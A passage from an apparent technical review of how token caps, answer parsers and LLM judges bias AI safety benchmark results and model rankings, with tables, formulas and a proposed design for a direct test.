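| Model on MMLU | Reported accuracy | If all unparsed answers were wrong | If all were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 53.2% | 46.6% | 59.0% |
| Largest | 82.1% | 77.7% | 83.1% |

The reported gap of 28.9 points could therefore be as small as 18.7 or as large as 36.5. The larger model is clearly better in either case.

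Garg and Sagtani also had a judge score each answer as 2 if it was correct and complete, 1 if it was partly correct or incomplete, and 0 otherwise. On MMLU, the judge gave a 2 to only 58.3% of the largest model's answers, while the model's accuracy measured by answer letters was 82.1%. They attribute this difference mainly to the judge's view of quality and treat truncation as a separate cause.

The study doesn't cleanly separate the two. Under the scoring rules, a correct letter followed by half an explanation may deserve a 1 for being incomplete, so a judge could follow the rules exactly and still produce much of the gap. But truncation doesn't always lower the judge's score. On MedQA, the cap cut off more than half the answers, yet the judge gave the largest model full marks 88.8% of the time. Only 83.3% of that model's readable letters were correct. The paper also attributes the same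 parse failures to truncation in one passage and to answer format in another. Rerunning the same questions with a larger cap and the same judge would show how much of each problem truncation caused.

### Parsers that find the wrong answer

A parser can also return an answer that the model never gave. If the token cap stops a model before its final answer, a parser that falls back on a looser rule may pick up a number from the middle of the calculation. In the results, this would look like an ordinary wrong answer, or occasionally a correct one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists the parser among the first things to check when an evaluation result won't reproduce.

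The choice of parser can change a score far more than truncation usually does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a capability test in which three parsers scored the same Qwen3-8B answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 90.4% when the parser took the last number in the answer, 87.9% when it required a number after a special marker, and 54.6% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs.

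The answer-extraction rule that gives the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. Taking the last number as the answer usually works for a complete response, but in a truncated one, that number is whatever the model was calculating when it reached the cap. *Phantom Gains* rejects the last-number rule for this reason and accepts only a boxed answer or an explicit statement such as "the answer is". It also records which of these two rules found each answer, so if a model stops using boxes after further training, the evaluator can recognise the change in format and not mistake it for a loss of ability.

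Judges can fail in the same way. *Retrieved but not ranked* used a judge that wrote out its reasoning, and 63.3% of its 2,000 responses hit the cap but still yielded a readable verdict, presumably because the parser had picked up a provisional judgement. The researchers excluded the whole condition, noting that "a parsed response is not a concluded one". A safety evaluator who counts only parse failures would miss this problem.

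### The truncation audit in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on refusals. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, runs each model 40 times on every prompt to place the model on a difficulty scale. Two of its four categories measure safety behaviour directly, by testing whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they avoid refusing harmless ones. The other two cover following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to agree with false claims.

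For each model and category, they calculate the truncation rate t and the gap Δ between the pass rate of truncated trials and that of complete trials. They multiply the two and flag any result of 0.04 or more, ignoring its sign. Let p_C be the pass rate of the complete trials and p_T that of the truncated ones. The overall pass rate is

$$p = (1-t)\,p_C + t\,p_T = p_C + t(p_T-p_C) = p_C + t\Delta$$

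tΔ equals p − p_C, the amount by which the score would change if the evaluator dropped the truncated trials. Wang and colleagues incorrectly describe tΔ as an upper bound on the error from truncation.

The error depends on what the truncated answers would have shown if the model had finished them. Let f be the pass rate they would have had. The score with all answers complete would be (1 − t)p_C + tf, so the error in the reported score is

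$$p - \big[(1-t)\,p_C + t f\big] = t\,(p_T - f)$$

Since f can be anything from 0 to 1, the error can be as large as t times the larger of p_T and 1 − p_T, which is between half the truncation rate and all of it. Suppose the cap cuts off 20% of trials, and truncated and complete trials both pass 60% of the time. The audit gives zero, but the score could be anywhere from 48% to 68% if every answer had been finished.

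For harmful requests, the evaluator can narrow this range. Wang and colleagues told their judge to count partial help as unsafe, regardless of caveats. If the judge applies this rule consistently, an unsafe fragment stays unsafe however the answer continues. Only a safe verdict could change, so truncation can make the model look safer than it is by at most t times p_T. The paper doesn't give p_T, but it can't exceed 1 + Δ when Δ is negative, because p_C can't exceed 1. The last column of the table uses that limit.

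| Model, harmful requests | Truncated | Gap Δ | Audit result, in points | Most that safety could be overstated, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.9% | −0.44 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | −0.12 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.0% | −0.26 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | −0.32 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.9% | −0.08 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The audit flags only the first model, but the possible error for R1-Distill-Llama-8B is almost as large. It is easy to miss because that model's gap is small. Both errors are worst-case estimates, and the real ones are probably smaller.

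In refusal tests, truncated trials passed less often than complete ones for all nine models in the main group. In a second group of five, the same was true of every model except phi-4, which almost never reached the cap. This pattern is expected if refusals are short and harmful answers are long. Dropping truncated trials would therefore make nearly all of these models look safer, by about 10 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

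Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B reached the cap mainly because adversarial prompts sent it into loops of stray accent marks. A larger cap would only have produced more accent marks. It makes little sense to ask how such an answer would have ended, so evaluators should report these loops as a separate kind of failure.

Truncation hardly affected the over-refusal test for the main group, where no model lost more than 0.2% of its answers. The same cap can therefore distort a model's refusal rate on harmful requests while leaving its over-refusal rate almost unchanged. But in the second group, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 9.5% of its answers on harmless requests and 11.6% on harmful ones, even after Wang and colleagues had raised its cap.

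Raising the token cap made the biggest difference in the test of resistance to false claims. The truncation rate for Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 95.7% to 8.1% with a cap of 24,287 tokens, and the rate for another reasoning model, Falcon-H1R-7B, fell from 81% to 1.9% in a rerun. Flagged results in the second group fell from eight to three out of 20. Part of that improvement may come from a fix to the scoring program, which had previously included the models' reasoning when checking whether they followed instructions.

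### Would finished answers contain more refusals?

Wang and colleagues don't report refusal rates before and after raising the cap, so their audit can't show how many truncated answers would have become refusals. No well-known study appears to have varied only the output cap and measured both refusal and over-refusal in reasoning models.

Experiments on how reasoning leads to refusal do measure safety, though the evidence they provide is indirect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) fixed a model's reasoning and then sampled its final answer. The model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less than when the reasoning could also vary. The reasoning therefore influences the decision, and an evaluator can't assume that a model had already decided when it began to reason.

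The classifier in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* could often predict a refusal from the first reasoning token. For open-weight models, an evaluator could use such predictions to estimate q, the share of refusals among missing verdicts. This estimate could be biased, because the classifier is trained on finished answers, which may differ from those that ran out of tokens.

Evaluators can also fill in missing answers by stopping the reasoning early and making the model answer at once, but this could make the model look safer than it is when allowed to finish reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some reasoning models with poor safety scores, an internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply towards the end of the reasoning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the marker that ends it, the models refused more often.

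### Practical checks

Evaluators should save the stop reason for every response, along with separate token counts for reasoning and visible text where the provider reports them. They should do the same for the judge's responses, since a judge can also run out of tokens.

Published results should include truncation and parse-failure rates for each model and each set of prompts. An average can hide a model with a tenth of its answers cut off or unreadable when several others lose less than 4%, as in *ATLAS*. Garg and Sagtani recommend a cap that keeps truncation below 5%. That target is sensible, but it can still leave the refusal rate uncertain by up to five points, which is too much to distinguish two models that differ by two points.

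If a model often reaches the token cap, the evaluator should rerun it with a larger cap. Chakma and colleagues also ran the model a second time at the old cap, which is worth copying because it shows how much the results change by chance. If the evaluator also cuts stored answers to test smaller caps, the token count has to include hidden reasoning. If truncation stays high after several increases in the cap, the model may be looping.

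Finally, someone should read the failures, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the evaluator in the opening example reads all 60. In 25 cases the model had given harmful instructions before the cap stopped it, in 10 it had clearly refused but the parser missed the refusal, and the other 25 are empty. The model therefore refused between 340 and 365 of the 500 prompts, or 68% to 73%. This range is five points wide instead of 12, and it excludes the 75% obtained by dropping the missing cases.

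## When these effects change which model ranks as safer

People often use safety scores to decide which of two models is safer. A token cap or judge that shifts both scores equally does not change their ranking. The ranking changes only when the errors in the two scores differ by more than the models' true scores do.

### The condition for a reversal

Let α_A and α_B be the true shares of harmful answers from models A and B. Let m be the rate that the test reports for a model and e its error, so that m = α + e. Then

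$$m_B - m_A = (\alpha_B-\alpha_A) + (e_B-e_A)$$

The observed gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two errors. If B is truly more harmful, the test ranks B as safer when e_A − e_B is larger than α_B − α_A.

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests and model B to 12%, but B writes longer answers. The output cap cuts off 10% of A's harmful answers and 40% of B's before the harmful part, so the test misses them. The measured rates are then 9% for A and 7.2% for B, which makes B look safer. The order reverses because the cap lowers B's rate by 4.8 points and A's by only 1, and that difference of 3.8 points is larger than the true gap of 2. If the cap had hidden 40% of both models' harmful answers, the measured rates would have been 6% and 7.2%, which is a smaller gap but the right order.

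When the only errors are missed harmful answers, the order reverses if

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_B}{\mathrm{TPR}_A} < \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B}$$

where TPR is the share of a model's harmful answers that the test catches. Here the right-hand side is 0.83. The test catches 90% of A's harmful answers, so it reverses the order if it catches less than 75% of B's. If A's true rate were 5%, the test would have to catch less than 37.5% of B's. Models with similar true rates are therefore much easier to put in the wrong order.

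False alarms can distort the ranking more than misses because most answers in this example are harmless. A judge that missed no harmful answers but wrongly flagged 2.3% of A's harmless answers and none of B's would make A look worse than B. A judge with no false alarms would have to miss more than a sixth of B's harmful answers to have the same effect.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the judge in the capped test wrongly flags 3% of B's harmless answers because they are long, and none of A's. This raises B's reported rate from 7.2% to 9.8%, which makes the ranking correct by luck. An evaluator who then replaced the judge with a perfect one but kept the cap would make the ranking wrong.

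### A gap that was mostly judge error

Beyer and colleagues found a published comparison in which the judge's errors differed between models. In 2024, Guan and colleagues published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. According to an automated judge, o1 gave safe answers to 87.5% of the prompts and Claude to 78.9%. (Beyer and colleagues estimated these figures by counting pixels on a chart.) That difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.004). Based on human checks, however, the rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, a difference that is not significant (p ≈ 0.38).

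If the human labels are right, only 2 points of the observed 8.6-point gap are real, and the other 6.6 come from judge error. The judge understated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5. The order stayed the same because the judge made the larger error on Claude, which was already behind. If the two errors had been swapped, Claude would have scored 4.6 points higher than o1.

Beyer and colleagues did not establish why the judge was harsher on Claude, so their result is evidence that the judge's errors were unequal across models, but not that length caused them. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that length can cause such errors. They think it plausible that HarmBench's attack success rates fall at longer outputs because the judge's error rates change with output length.

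### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 harmful requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, then judged every answer under 12 prompts.

Zhang wrote 12 prompts for the judge, all with the same definition of harm. Six called for a claim-by-claim assessment of the answer, and six called for one overall verdict. In each group of six, three prompts gave the judge an expert persona and three used neutral language.

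| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest swing from rewording alone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |

DeepSeek's rate changed by 24.2 points, with a 95% interval of 20.4 to 28.7. Most of this change came from rewording instructions that were meant to be equivalent. The third version in each group was usually the harshest, though it differed from the others in little more than phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" in place of "senior AI safety evaluator".

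The rankings changed much less than the rates. Zhang compared them with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The mean was 0.89, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.96. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differ on fewer than one pair on average.

In the published rates, only three of the 180 comparisons (15 pairs of models under each of 12 prompts) depart from the usual order, and three more are ties. Claude ranked worse than GLM-5 under two prompts and better than Kimi under one, each time by less than two points. Harsh prompts raised the rates of most models together, and the error the models shared did not affect their order.

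Zhang also repeatedly resampled the 400 requests and counted how often at least two prompts disagreed about a pair of models.

| Pair | Resamples with a disagreement |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7% |
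| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% |
| Each of the other eight pairs | 1.0% or less |

These percentages overstate how often a single prompt would give an unusual order, because a reversal under one of the 12 prompts is enough to count. Claude ranked as safer than GLM-5 under nine of the 12. The reversals mostly involve models in the middle of the ranking, as the condition above predicts for models with similar rates. Only DeepSeek, the least safe model, has a stable place at its end of the ranking. MiniMax, the safest, swapped places with GPT-4.1 in about half of the resamples, although Zhang describes both ends as stable.

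The type of request matters even more. On the 100 requests about copyright, the harmful rate changed by 39.6 points between judge prompts. It changed by no more than 5.4 points in any other category, and not at all for harassment. If these figures are averages over the six models, copyright accounts for about 10 points of the 13.4-point average change in a model's overall rate. A benchmark about weapons or hacking would probably be much less sensitive to the wording of the judge prompt.

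A second experiment divided the prompts among three judge models, and mean τ fell to 0.74, or about two disagreements in 15 pairs. Because each judge received different prompts, this result does not separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. Some of the paper's secondary figures need checking, since GLM-5's swing is 18.6 points in the main results but 6.4 in a check on unreadable verdicts.

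Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of length. The paper doesn't report an output cap or the length of the answers, and any length effect shared by all 12 prompts wouldn't show up in the results.

### Changing the whole scorer

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, HarmBench's classifier and a smaller model trained for StrongREJECT. They ran ten attack methods against 25 models on HarmBench's 300 requests that don't involve copyright, and used both judges to score the same 5,269,564 outputs. StrongREJECT's judge has a stricter definition of success, and its success rates were consistently lower. A constant difference between the judges would not have changed the models' ranking, but the difference varied by up to 24% across models and up to 25% for particular attacks. It varied clearly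 even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

Here too, length bias could be a cause, but the study doesn't separate it from different definitions of harm or unfamiliar writing styles, which could also contribute. The judges read complete answers, so truncation before judging can't be the explanation. The comparison had no human labels, so it shows that at least one judge was wrong but not which one.

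The ranking effects are clearer in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). They paired each of five safety benchmarks' prompt sets with each benchmark's scorer and tested every combination on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer scored that same answer. Changing the scorer moved the rates of harmful answers more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9), though with 13 models the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.05).

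Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest. Two models that other developers had modified to stop them refusing stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Both the prompts and the scorers changed between rankings, so the scorer can't account for all of the movement.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models, run both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. One scaffold split each question into parts and often dropped the multiple-choice options. On the same sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a relative shift of 35.6 points, which is enough to reverse almost any ranking of the two. Gringras also found that replacing the judge with a search for refusal keywords would have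 created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

### Sampling error

Some reversals are due to chance. Beyer and colleagues point out that commonly used datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

In the example with true rates of 10% and 12%, a perfect test with 400 prompts would still rank B as safer about one time in six, if the two models' results were independent. The test would need about 1,900 prompts to bring the margin of error on the gap down to 2 points. Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the ranking more reliable, because some prompts are harder for both.

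More prompts reduce sampling error but not the error from the cap. With 400 prompts, the reversed gap of 1.8 points could be due to chance, and a careful evaluator would call the result a tie. With 10,000 prompts, the same gap is more than four standard errors from zero, and the evaluator would confidently report the wrong order.

### A ranking test on reasoning accuracy

The closest thing to a direct test of whether output caps change model rankings measures ability, not safety. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with seven output caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, on three reasoning benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

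| Benchmark | Cap | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen 3 32B, 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1% |
| GPQA | 512 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% |
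| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The leading model changed with the token cap on every benchmark. The leads at 4,096 tokens on MATH-500 and GPQA were not statistically significant, but the others in the table were.

Some of these rank positions depend on which models finish within the token cap. Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off 59.7% of Qwen's answers on GPQA but only 0.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's. On MATH-500 at the same cap, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen led on the questions that all four models finished. Those questions are probably easier than average, so the second ranking can't simply be treated as correct.

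One result suggests that the study needed repeated runs. The study used greedy decoding, so an answer that finishes under one cap should be identical under a larger one. Yet on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, a finished correct answer became wrong under a larger cap. Variation between supposedly identical runs is a more likely explanation than the overthinking that Guedes de Souza and Panisson propose, since the paper doesn't describe telling the models about the cap.

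The reversals may not carry over to safety scores, because cutting off an answer almost always counts against a model in an accuracy test but can help it in a safety test.

### What a direct test of safety rankings would need

A direct test would give the same models the same harmful and harmless prompts and vary the token caps and scoring rules together, because the effect of a cap depends on the scoring rule.

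For ordinary language models, most of the effort goes into scoring. The evaluator lets each model finish its answers, saves several per prompt, and cuts the stored text at five lengths. The evaluator then scores every version with three scorers and counts missing verdicts in three ways, which gives 45 rankings from one set of answers. Agents need to be compared at matched token budgets, especially because gaps between models can widen at large budgets.

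The caps should range from one that cuts off many answers to one that cuts off almost none. *Inference for Reasoning Models* shows that this range can be narrow. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% with a 256-token cap, which cut off 59.2% of its answers, and 92.0% with a 512-token cap, which cut off 3.0%.

The test also needs a reference ranking from people who label complete answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their labels would give the judge's true and false positive rates for each model, and the evaluator could then solve Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the true rate:

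$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

In their example of two equally safe systems with measured rates of 46% and 60%, this correction gives 50% for both. It works only with enough hand-labeled examples. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking 100. If 50 of those were harmless, a false positive rate of 16% would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is far too large to correct a 2-point gap.

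The evaluator would estimate intervals for rank changes by resampling the prompts, keeping all the models' answers to each prompt together. For each pair of models, the evaluator would report how much the gap between their scores changes when the token cap or scorer changes, with a 95% interval, and the share of resamples in which their order flips. A repeat run at the same cap would serve as a control.

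No published paper appears to have run this test on a safety benchmark or rerun a published safety leaderboard under different caps, though a leaderboard's operators may have done so without writing it up. The claim that length and caps reverse safety rankings is therefore inferred from the separate effects.

The evidence that safety rankings can change is stronger for token caps than for judges' length preferences. In Wang and colleagues' refusal tests, the largest possible error from truncation differed by 12 points between two of the models, enough to reverse many rankings if the actual errors were near those maximums. Length affected the safety judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested so little that it could reorder only models that were already nearly tied.
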